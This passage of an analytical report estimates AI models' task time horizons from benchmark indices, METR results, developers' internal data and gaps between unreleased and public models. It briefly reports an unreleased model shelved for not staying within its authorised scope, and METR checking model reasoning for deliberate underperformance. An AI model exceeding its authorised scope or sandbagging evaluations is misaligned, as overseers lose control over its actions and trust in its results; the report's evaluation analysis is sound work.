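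Here s is the standard deviation of the models around the line, n is the number of models, x is the new model's score, x̄ is the average of the old scores, and S is the sum of their squared distances from x̄. More data shrink the confidence variance towards zero, but the prediction variance never falls below s². Both variances grow as x moves away from x̄, because an error in the line's slope causes larger errors further from the middle of the data.

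On 7 April 2026, before METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, Donahue estimated the model's horizon from an index built on developers' own reported scores. Donahue also published the data. A straight line through the 14 models released since September 2024 reproduces the estimate of 16.4 hours, and the formulas above then give these 95% intervals:

| Score on Donahue's index | Estimated 50% horizon | Confidence interval (line) | Prediction interval (one model) |
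|---|---|---|---|
| 154 (middle of the data) | 2.1 hours | 1.9–2.4 hours | 1.4–3.1 hours |
| 187 (Mythos Preview) | 16.4 hours | 13–21 hours | 11–25 hours |
| 207 (20 points higher) | 58 hours | 42–81 hours | 35–96 hours |

The fit has an R² of 0.977, but the horizons in it run from 20 minutes to 12 hours. Over a range that wide, R² can be high even when individual estimates are off by 50%.

The prediction interval also assumes that the straight line continues past the last tested model. Donahue tried six shapes of curve on a larger set of 19 models, and the estimates for Mythos Preview ranged from 7.7 to 27 hours, wider than the interval in the table. Testing the method on held-out models gives little evidence about which shape is right, because most of those models fall in the middle of the range. When Donahue left out one model at a time, the median error was 9%, but the line underestimated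 Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer in the data, by about 25%.

An analyst also can't apply one index's conversion to another. On Donahue's scale, the horizon doubles every 11 points. Applying the five-point rule to the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on that scale would have predicted an 80% horizon of 4.4 hours, while Donahue's line gave 2.7 hours.

All these calculations predict the figure METR would publish with its existing tasks. The models scatter around Donahue's line by only about 0.25 doublings, far less than the 0.95 implied by METR's interval for Opus 4.6, probably because METR tested every model on much the same tasks. The uncertainty in an estimate of the current true level must also include the error that these results share.

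### Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex

The two models came out on 5 February 2026, and METR published their horizons 15 days later. In between, an analyst on a public forum estimated both horizons. The analyst added four newer benchmarks to the ECI's data and refitted the index on ten benchmarks of difficult reasoning or agentic work. The analyst then converted the scores to horizons using the eight models METR had measured since o3, with more weight on the stronger ones.

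| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess of the analyst's followers | 7.9 hours | 8.7 hours |
| Analyst's estimate, after a discount | 8.7 hours | 8.25 hours |
| METR's result, with interval | 12.0 hours (5.3–66) | 5.8 hours (3.2–14) |

The analyst had four published scores for Opus 4.6 and three for GPT-5.3-Codex. Both models had scores on only one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, and Codex led there by two points. The fitted estimate for Opus 4.6 was still far above the crowd's guess, largely because of its score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that was the hardest benchmark according to the fit. The analyst suspected that both developers had published their most flattering results, so chose lower estimates that were closer together.

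Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many scores, including a very high one on ARC-AGI-2. When the analyst added them, the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 fell and that of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, rose. This moved GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither model had a new score. Ho and colleagues had described this error in D.

METR published its results on the same day as the analyst's revision, and measured a time horizon for Opus 4.6 twice as long as for GPT-5.3-Codex. The analyst's original estimate was about half a doubling too low for Opus 4.6 and about half a doubling too high for Codex. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the geometric mean of the two estimates was 8.5 hours, compared with 8.4 for METR's measurements. The method estimated the February frontier well but failed to distinguish between the two companies' models. However, this test covered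 only two models, and both estimates were well within METR's intervals.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview's time horizon has been estimated more often than any other model's, and the estimates vary widely. The highest, about 87 hours, came from an analyst who used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which draws mostly on internal benchmarks. Anthropic had fitted its models' scores with a line that rose 4.28 times as fast after Opus 4.6. The analyst assumed that growth in the time horizon had sped up by the same factor, from one doubling every three months to one every 0.7 months. Two months at that rate is 2.86 doublings, which raises a time horizon of 12 hours to 87.

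The weak step is using the slope after the bend. At 67.4 points a year, that slope implies a gain of 11 points in two months, but the analyst read a gap of only seven or eight points off Anthropic's plot. At five points per doubling, that gap gives an estimate of 32 to 36 hours. The analyst warned that the figures were extremely uncertain and thought the jump was probably an outlier.

In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant used a more direct method, fitting log horizons to AECI scores read off the same kind of plot. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reached much the same figures from the AECI. After Anthropic recalculated the index using 11 evaluations instead of 25, the consultant repeated the regression in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*.

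| Estimate for Mythos Preview | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| From the AECI's change of slope | 87 hours | none given |
| *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Todd | about 40 hours | about 6 hours |
| *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* | 33.8 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Donahue | about 16 hours | 2.7 hours |
| METR's result, early version | at least 16 hours | 3.1 hours |

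METR's result of "at least 16 hours" does not show which of these estimates is more accurate. The longest task in its suite at the time took 30 hours and very few took more than 16, so models with time horizons of 34 and 87 hours would have produced nearly the same results. The result could have ruled out only an estimate well below 16 hours. The 87-hour estimate is above the upper end of METR's interval, 55 hours, but that upper end is too unreliable to rule the estimate out.

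The 80% horizon is a better test because it was within the suite's range. Donahue's estimate was 13% too low, while the AECI estimates made before the result were nearly twice METR's figure. If the 80% horizon had also grown by 2.86 doublings since Opus 4.6, it would have been 8.5 hours, or 2.7 times METR's figure.

Even this test is flawed, because METR tested a version from February or March, while Anthropic scored the launch version. The consultant notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cyber tests, and thinks a similar gap in software engineering is plausible. If so, the AECI estimates could have been right about the launch version. Donahue's estimate would look worse, because it also used launch scores but was lower than METR's result for what may have been a weaker model.

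### Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours

Naam reports that later in 2026 Todd posted a chart, based on the AECI, that gave the most powerful available models time horizons of 30 to 40 hours. These are probably 50% horizons, because Naam's own comparisons imply six to nine hours at 80% success. According to Faisal, the nearest METR result, from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, is a working week, about 40 hours, for models including GPT-6 Astra.

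Forty hours is at the top of Todd's range, so the estimate looks good, but the comparison is loose. The older AECI conversions used results from METR's previous suite, while METR's November figure comes from its new one. The AECI also covers only Anthropic's models, and GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's. A rounded "working week" could mean anything from perhaps 30 to 50 hours.

The November result is more informative about the spring estimates. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 149 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, or 1.4 doublings at Faisal's reported rate of one every 3.6 months. If Mythos Preview had been at 34 to 40 hours in April, a model on trend in September would have been at roughly 87 to 104 hours. Working backwards from 40 hours gives about 16 hours for April, the same as Donahue's estimate. Either the AECI conversions were too high, or Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend,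 or an equally capable model scores fewer hours on the new suite than on the old one. Results for Mythos Preview on the new tasks would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Naam's objection to benchmark horizons also applies to these conversions. Naam estimates that the horizon on real tasks at 80% success is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. By those estimates, the converted figures are 33 and 41 times too long for that work, though they could still be accurate predictions of METR's results.

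### Flattering scores and differences between developers

Early estimates rely on scores that developers report about their own models. Donahue cites a comparison of 180 pairs of results in which developers' figures averaged 1.13 percentage points higher than independent ones. A constant exaggeration does not bias the estimate if the analyst also uses developers' scores for the older models, because the regression already accounts for it. But it matters near the top of a benchmark, where the curve is flat and one point changes the implied capability far more than in the middle.

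Errors in the benchmark have a similar effect. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. From that score, Donahue estimated a horizon of 11 hours, and another analyst estimated 34. A score of 93.9% means the odds of solving a problem are about 15 to 1. If 5% of the problems were faulty and no model could solve them, the odds on the remaining problems would be 85 to 1. Epoch AI rescales scores on benchmarks with a known error rate for this reason, but the rate is often unknown. The second analyst never published a full analysis because, without the error rate, the horizon "could really be anything".

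Developers may also train their models towards popular tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this by estimating capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers had reported and from benchmarks that none of them had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference that could easily be due to chance (the average p-value was 0.22). If it were real, it would lengthen the horizon by 56% under the conversion formula.

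Selective reporting is harder to correct, because a fit that ignores missing scores treats them as missing at random. Suppose a developer runs ten tests, each of which estimates the model's level with a standard error of 4 ECI points, and publishes the best five. The average of those five will be about 3 points too high, which makes the estimated 80% horizon 1.5 times as long as it should be. Independent results reduce the problem as they arrive. Only 14 of the ECI's 59 benchmarks depend on developers' reports, and nearly all of those are old tests that no longer separate leading models. But few independent results exist in a model's first days, when the nowcast is most useful. An analyst can at least check whether the developer left out benchmarks that it reported for its previous model.

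The conversion also differs between developers. Applying the formula of Ho and colleagues to four of the capabilities they list gives these results:

| Model | Horizon from the formula | METR's figure on its original suite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 min | 56 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 43 min | 86 min |
| o3 | 108 min | 94 min |
| GPT-5 | 181 min | 138 min |

Both Anthropic models did better on METR's tasks than the formula predicts, and both OpenAI models did worse. Ho and colleagues cite Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found that a second number describes much of what a single capability score misses. Burnham called this number "Claudiness". It measures how closely a model fits a profile common among Claude models, with strong coding but weak vision and mathematics. METR's tasks are mostly software work, so they favour models with that profile.

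Adding a fixed correction for each developer is an unreliable remedy because the correction depends on the benchmarks in the index. In the February analysis, which used mostly agentic and difficult reasoning tests, earlier Anthropic models had slightly underperformed their predictions and several OpenAI models had beaten theirs. Opus 4.6 then beat its prediction, while GPT-5.3-Codex fell short. Fitting one developer's models alone avoids the problem, but it leaves few models to fit and can't estimate another developer's model. The AECI regression used this approach and had an R² above 0.99.

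Meta's Muse Spark scored almost the same as Claude Opus 4.5 on Donahue's index, so the line gave both about five hours. But Muse Spark's score came from strong results on images and health questions, and it trailed Opus 4.6 on command-line work and software repair. Five hours is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for Muse Spark, and an analyst could reasonably lower the estimate before METR tested it.

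## Unreleased systems and what developers' internal data show

An analyst could estimate a time horizon for Muse Spark because Meta had published the model's scores. Developers publish few scores or none for models they have not released, so estimates of the current frontier depend on leaks, announcements and what companies let outside evaluators see.

Even a perfect measurement of every public model would give only a lower bound on the capabilities of the best existing models, because developers may have more capable models that they have not released. Leaving out unreleased models can therefore make an estimate of the existing frontier too low, but never too high.

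### Stating the gap in points or months

Epoch AI has compared closed models with open ones, whose weights anyone can download, and its method also suits unreleased systems. The gap in capability points is the difference between the two frontiers' scores on one date. The gap in months is the time the public frontier takes to reach the level that the existing frontier has already reached. On a steady trend:

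gap in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

A 7-point gap equals six months of progress at 14 points a year, but three months at 28. Anyone who states a gap in months should therefore also state the rate of progress.

The gap between unreleased and public models is harder to measure than the gap between closed and open ones. Open and closed models both have public release dates, but an unreleased model could be dated from the end of its training, its first use inside the company or the completion of its safety tests, and these may be months apart. The length of the gap is also a censored observation until a public model catches up, like the reporting lag of an untested model. An average of completed gaps will therefore be too short, because longer gaps are more likely to be left out.

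### How large the gap has been

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 on the AECI, its own version of the Epoch index, and the line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, while Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released to the public the same month, scored only 1.0 above it. The gap between the two models was between 4 and 5 points, or about four months of progress at the line's rate. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) measures the jump to Mythos Preview from Opus 4.6 rather than Opus 4.7, so its figure is larger.

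The gap is shorter when measured by calendar dates. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public form of Mythos, 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview and between 70 and 100 days after METR's test in March. The two results are compatible if Anthropic's progress had sped up. METR later estimated the pace at 1.9 times the old rate, which would close a gap of 4.5 points in about two months. Neither figure compares Mythos Preview with the best public model from any company, because the AECI covers only Anthropic's models.

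In July 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that an unreleased experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They said OpenAI did not plan to release anything that good at mathematics for several months. GPT-5, a different model, came out 19 days later. The contest result was a measurement, but the delay of "several months" was only OpenAI's plan and applied only to mathematics.

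Even less is public about GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 51 days later, on 18 November. Outsiders have no score for the shelved model, so they don't know how far ahead of released models it was.

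| Case | Size of the gap | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | 4–5 AECI points | Developer's measurement |
| Mythos Preview and Fable 5 | 63 days from announcement, 70–100 from METR's test | Recorded dates |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | "Several months" | Developer's stated plan |
| GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | 51 days from the report of its shelving | Press report, no score |
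| Anthropic's Model 2 | At least 97 days on 5 November 2026 | Training date given to METR, gap still open |

Model 2 finished training in July and is the oldest of the three unreleased 2026 models that METR described. In Rodriguez's comparison, it is ahead of every public model.

A range of two to six months covers these cases reasonably well, but it is a judgment. The cases come from two companies, and somebody chose to disclose or leak each one. Companies may have kept larger gaps secret, and nobody pays attention when an ordinary model is released soon after it is completed.

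The gap also reflects how heavily developers use their models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, has the loose impression that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power on their models as ordinary customers do. OpenAI's own records are firmer, and show that its median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October. With that budget, a public model may do things few outsiders have seen.

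### Putting a range of gaps into a nowcast

If the public frontier takes g months to reach today's existing frontier, then estimating today's existing frontier is the same as forecasting the public frontier g months ahead. The variance formula for forecasts applies, with k + g in place of k.

In the earlier illustration, the last measured horizon was 12 hours, the developer had released that model three months before, and horizons doubled every four months. With the same inputs, different gaps give these results:

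| Gap in months | Estimated horizon of the existing frontier | Factor for one sd | Two-in-three range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 hours | 2.2 | 9–44 hours |
| 2 | 29 hours | 2.3 | 12–66 hours |
| 4 | 40 hours | 2.4 | 17–99 hours |
| 6 | 57 hours | 2.6 | 22–148 hours |
| Anywhere from 2 to 6 | 40 hours | 2.5 | 16–101 hours |

In the last row, every gap between two and six months is equally likely. The variances combine as they did for METR's rules on cheated runs. The resulting range is barely wider than the one for a gap of exactly four months, because most of the width of both comes from measurement error in the 12-hour starting point. Ignoring the gap causes a larger error, since it halves the estimate. A rough average gap is therefore worth including even if its spread is largely unknown.

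These figures assume that unreleased models follow the public trend. When an analyst knows of a specific unreleased model, as anyone could after the Mythos leak of 26 March, that model's likely jump in capability is better evidence than an average gap.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most of what outsiders know about unreleased models in late 2026 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to Anthropic's staff and data from 12 August to 29 October and published its report on 5 November. According to an unsigned summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people.

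METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon end it. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees. As thezvi records from the report, they also saw:

- benchmark and AECI scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amounts agents spent on them
- past gains in algorithmic efficiency and model strength, both in pretraining (the first stage of training, on large amounts of general data) and in reinforcement learning
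- figures for training compute, staff numbers, code written and spending on AI agents
- staff surveys, internal documents on research done autonomously by AI, and a forecast of a future model's results

METR got far more access than outsiders usually do, but Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded certain topics. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models. METR relied largely on results Anthropic had produced, so its assessment was closer to an audit than to a fresh set of tests.

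METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered interviews and redacted data, and concluded overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

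| Estimate of Anthropic's speed-up | Central figure | Range | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 | none given | – |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | none given | – |
| METR, from AECI scores | 1.9 | 1.5–2.8 | Statistical error |
| METR, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | – | 1.1–2.9 | Choice of method |
| METR, with other developers' models added | 1.4 | none given | – |
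| METR's overall conclusion | about 2 | 1.3–3 | Judgment of the team |

The 95% interval describes uncertainty within one analysis. A different but defensible analysis could give a figure as low as 1.1, which is almost no speed-up. Most of the METR staff on the project settled on about two, but METR reports considerable disagreement within the team.

The figure of 1.7 comes from the system card Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it included newer, unreleased models. If the old rate was 13.6 points a year, the two estimates correspond to 23 and 26 points a year, a difference of nearly 3 points after one year. That difference is well within the statistical error, so the change from 1.7 to 1.9 is weak evidence that progress sped up further during 2026.

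The unreleased models are more useful for telling a lasting change from a single jump. Three later models continue the steeper line, which makes it harder to argue that Mythos was a one-off step and that the rate was otherwise unchanged. thezvi observes that someone looking only at public models could argue this, and the result for Opus 4.7, which was close to the old line, fits that view.

The lower figure of 1.4 has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's early models may have scored below their real ability, which would make the later growth look too fast, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with competitors. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addresses the separate question of whether the whole industry has sped up, and finds acceleration on three of four measures.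 Anthropic's own rate is the relevant one for a nowcast of its unreleased models, but a nowcaster should not apply 1.9 to other developers.

### What caused the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up as of October 2026, with other causes playing a larger part in late 2025. Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. The two findings are partly compatible, because inputs include staff, data and experiments as well as training compute, but they make the 80% estimate look fragile.

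Employees' estimates were much higher. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People had given them with little thought, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the company by the same factor. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast but leaves the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged, the whole job takes 54% of its former time, a speed-up of only 1.85. Employees could therefore honestly answer 12 even when the measured speed-up is about two.

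If METR is right, outsiders had expected too small a speed-up. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either.

METR lists reasons its figure could be too high or too low. The AECI measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate progress on other work, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. The figure could be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again and the AECI has at times understated growth in real-world impact. Bot Mutiny also reports METR's warning that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. As models approach the top of a test, their scores stop reflecting further gains, which would tend to hide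 progress.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its broad conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether a finding depended on that material. Bot Mutiny lists the kinds of evidence that METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

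Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would disclose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks.

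Readers can examine the AECI argument because it is in the public report, but they have to trust that Anthropic scored its unreleased models correctly, that the redacted evidence supports a figure of about two, and that nothing Anthropic withheld would have changed that figure. The absence of visible bottlenecks is particularly hard to assess, because METR's view of them changed several times as it received more detail, none of which is public.

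METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. There are some reasons to trust that judgment. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, after which a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It also reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety. But METR notes that criticising redactions could lose it future access, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so an unwelcome finding could have hurt both.

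Public documents may lag behind private ones even when a company reports regularly. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). An outsider who relied on the public version alone would probably have underestimated the rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too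 small and too coarse to provide much information about risk.

### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

Anthropic's data suggest that public estimates are too low, while OpenAI's suggest that benchmark time horizons overstate how well agents do research work. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks had doubled since March but was still only 46% in October, and their rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks was 35%. OpenAI's researchers can use models that the public cannot, so these rates roughly reflect the company's most capable existing models.

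Agents' success depends heavily on the type of work. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. From August to October, the success rates for broader categories were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some work that looked complete contained mistakes that took people considerable time to correct.

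Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. This effect could be large. For example, if agents consistently succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, an increase in monitoring from 20% to 40% of the delegated work would raise overall success from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the models. The success rate can also understate progress, because researchers who trust a better model may give it harder problems. Repeating a fixed sample of tasks with each new model would separate improvement in the models from changes in the tasks.

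The two success rates in each month are enough to estimate a rough time horizon. The calculation below assumes that every task's length is the geometric midpoint of its range, either 2.8 or 5.7 hours, and draws METR's logistic curve through both points.

| Month | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
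| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the rates measured on benchmarks. The 80% horizon barely changed because the curve became flatter: the odds of success since March rose by a larger factor on longer tasks than on shorter ones. The 80% figures come from extending the curve well below two hours and are much less reliable. Still, whether progress inside OpenAI looks slow depends heavily on which success rate one chooses.

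Other internal evidence is more favourable to AI. In one OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer who used a 2024 model. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* describes another survey of 101 research staff, in which the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months to keep the agents. Both choices are hypothetical, but they show how an agent that fails at half its tasks can still be very useful, because a failed attempt wastes little of the researcher's time if it is quick to recognise.

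### Naam's horizons of minutes

Naam argues that benchmark-based charts misrepresent what AI can do at work, citing 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The ECI-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The gap is more than a hundredfold for the original AI 2027 scenario, a widely read forecast of a rapid takeoff in AI coding. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

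The OpenAI figure already allows for tasks that failed because the researcher's request was ambiguous or impossible, or because a tool broke. Naam raised the success rates to account for them. If 10% of the tasks were impossible, the October success rates on the rest would be 51% and 39%, and the rough curve above would give an 80% horizon of 26 minutes instead of 16. If 20% were impossible, the horizon would be 44 minutes. These adjustments lengthen the horizon less than threefold, so they can't account for a 33-fold gap.

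Experts' faster working times account for more of the gap. METR's horizons reflect the times of people new to a project, and Naam estimates that experts are up to ten times as fast. If an OpenAI researcher's 16 minutes correspond to 160 minutes on METR's scale, OpenAI's gap shrinks from 33-fold to 3.3-fold, and Google's from 41-fold to 4.1-fold. If experts are only three times as fast, the remaining gaps are 11-fold and 14-fold. The main uncertainty is therefore how much faster insiders are on these tasks. Timing OpenAI's researchers and outside professionals on the same sample of tasks could largely resolve it.

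The rest of the gap may come from the tidiness of benchmark tasks, which Naam also emphasises. OpenAI's breakdown supports this explanation. If agents fail at most inference-code tasks for reasons unrelated to length, even short tasks of that type lower the average, and overall success may reach 80% only on very short tasks. An 80% horizon of 16 minutes would then reflect the hardest types of work at least as much as the length of task agents can handle.

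The data also have weaknesses. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend. OpenAI changed its method between its September and November reports. The September data counted some assisted work as successful, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. Comparing the September success rate with the November figures for unassisted work would understate progress.

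Naam argues persuasively against using a benchmark horizon to describe AI research inside a company. The argument does not imply a smaller gap between public and unreleased models, since an unreleased model can be ahead of every public one and still fail at much of a researcher's work. A nowcast of research work therefore still needs separate estimates for the public and unreleased frontiers.

### What evaluators inside a company can tell the public

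A pre-release test can remove the reporting lag for one model, but it reveals little about the existing frontier because developers usually arrange such tests for models they are about to release. Evaluators also depend on the developer to explain what they are testing. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR, in its evaluation of GPT-5, used automated review of the model's reasoning to judge whether it was deliberately underperforming, and gained further confidence from OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist". Outsiders can't verify such answers themselves.

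METR later planned to assess whole companies instead of single models, according to its November 2025 progress report. Evaluators who work inside a company can learn about systems with no release date, and they can report quickly. METR published its findings seven days after its access to Anthropic ended.

Anthropic has since committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company continuously. McCandlish says that METR's 11-week assessment was separate from that commitment but illustrates why such evaluators are useful. A single visit provides no information about models trained after it ends, and a continuing presence would address that weakness. It would not by itself give the public more evidence, because if the company keeps the right to redact, embedded evaluators may know its most capable models well while everyone else receives a sentence or two about them. Evaluators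 at one company also cannot tell whether a competitor has a better model.

The most useful disclosure for a nowcast would be how many points the best internal model is ahead of the best public one on a named index and a stated date, with a range. McCandlish objects to revealing what drives progress, and a single number would reveal little about that. Competitors would learn how far behind they are, which a company may also want to keep secret, but an evaluator could convert the gap to months, round it to the nearest three, and still remove much of the guesswork.

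## How uncertain the current rate of progress is

A nowcaster uses a rate of progress to extrapolate from the last measurement to today, and a forecaster uses it again to extrapolate from today into the future. On 13 August 2026, the newest public model with a METR result was 161 days old. If an analyst on that date assumed a growth rate 0.6 doublings a year too low, the nowcast would be 0.26 doublings too low, and a forecast for the end of 2027, 505 days later, would be another 0.83 doublings too low.

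The choice of rate hardly matters over short periods. The table starts from METR's figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and applies four doubling times from METR's results.

| Doubling time | Horizon after two months | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 15 hours | 158 hours (4 working weeks) |
| 131 days | 17 hours | 570 hours (14 working weeks) |
| 110 days | 18 hours | 1,200 hours (30 working weeks) |
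| 89 days | 19 hours | 3,500 hours (88 working weeks) |

After two months, the highest figure is 1.3 times the lowest, a small difference compared with METR's interval for the starting point, which runs from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of about 13. After two years, the highest is 22 times the lowest, so the choice of rate matters more than the measurement error.

### Why METR's doubling times differ

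METR published most of these doubling times in January 2026. The 129-day figure comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which gives METR's fit as of October. The last row is the rate Faisal reports from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

| Models included | Task suite | Doubling time in days | 95% interval | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 | 162–223 | × 3.6 |
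| Since 2019 | January 2026, with old figures for the earliest models | 196 | none given | × 3.6 |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 | 129–211 | × 4.6 |
| Since 2023 | January 2026 | 131 | 107–161 | × 6.9 |
| Since 2023 | January 2026, with Opus 4.6 and the March correction | 129 | 104–158 | × 7.1 |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 | none given | × 10 |
| Since 2024 | January 2026 | 89 | none given | × 17 |
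| November 2026 update | TH2 | about 110 (3.6 months) | none reported | × 10 |

The starting date makes the most difference. A line fitted to all models since 2019 averages a slow early period with a faster recent one, so it is too flat for the present if progress really did speed up. Dropping the older models removes this bias but leaves less data. For models spread evenly over T years, the standard error of the slope is roughly:

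standard error = s · √12 / (T · √n)

Here s is the scatter of the models around the line and n is the number of models. If releases come at a steady pace, halving the period also halves n and makes the standard error 2.8 times as large. The 89-day rate is therefore the most current of the January figures but also the least certain.

In January 2026, Cotra had to choose between these rates to forecast the best time horizon at the end of the year. The leading model was at about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours because the recent trend might have been faster, and put the 80th percentile at 40 hours. Starting from five hours, a doubling time of 131 days would have given 32 hours, and 89 days would have given 77 hours.

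The task suite also affects the estimated rate. METR's new tasks in January lowered the estimated time horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones. This shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, both for models since 2023 and for models since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, partly because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The November rate comes from another new suite. At 110 days, progress appears to have slowed compared with January's 89 days but sped up compared with 131. Neither conclusion is safe until METR fits the same models over the same period on both suites.

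### How one recent model tilts the line

An unusually high result for the newest model makes the trend line steeper. If METR overestimates that model's level by δ doublings, the slope of an ordinary least-squares line rises by:

change in slope = δ · (t − t̄) / S

In this formula, t is the model's release date in years, t̄ is the average release date, and S is the sum of the squared distances of all release dates from that average. The next table assumes that a record-setting model is released every three months, that the true doubling time is 131 days, and that the last model's published level is one doubling too high. It also assumes that the forecaster starts from that published level.

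| Period fitted | Models | Fitted doubling time | Error two years ahead | Correlation of level and slope errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 13 | 125 days | × 2.4 | 0.44 |
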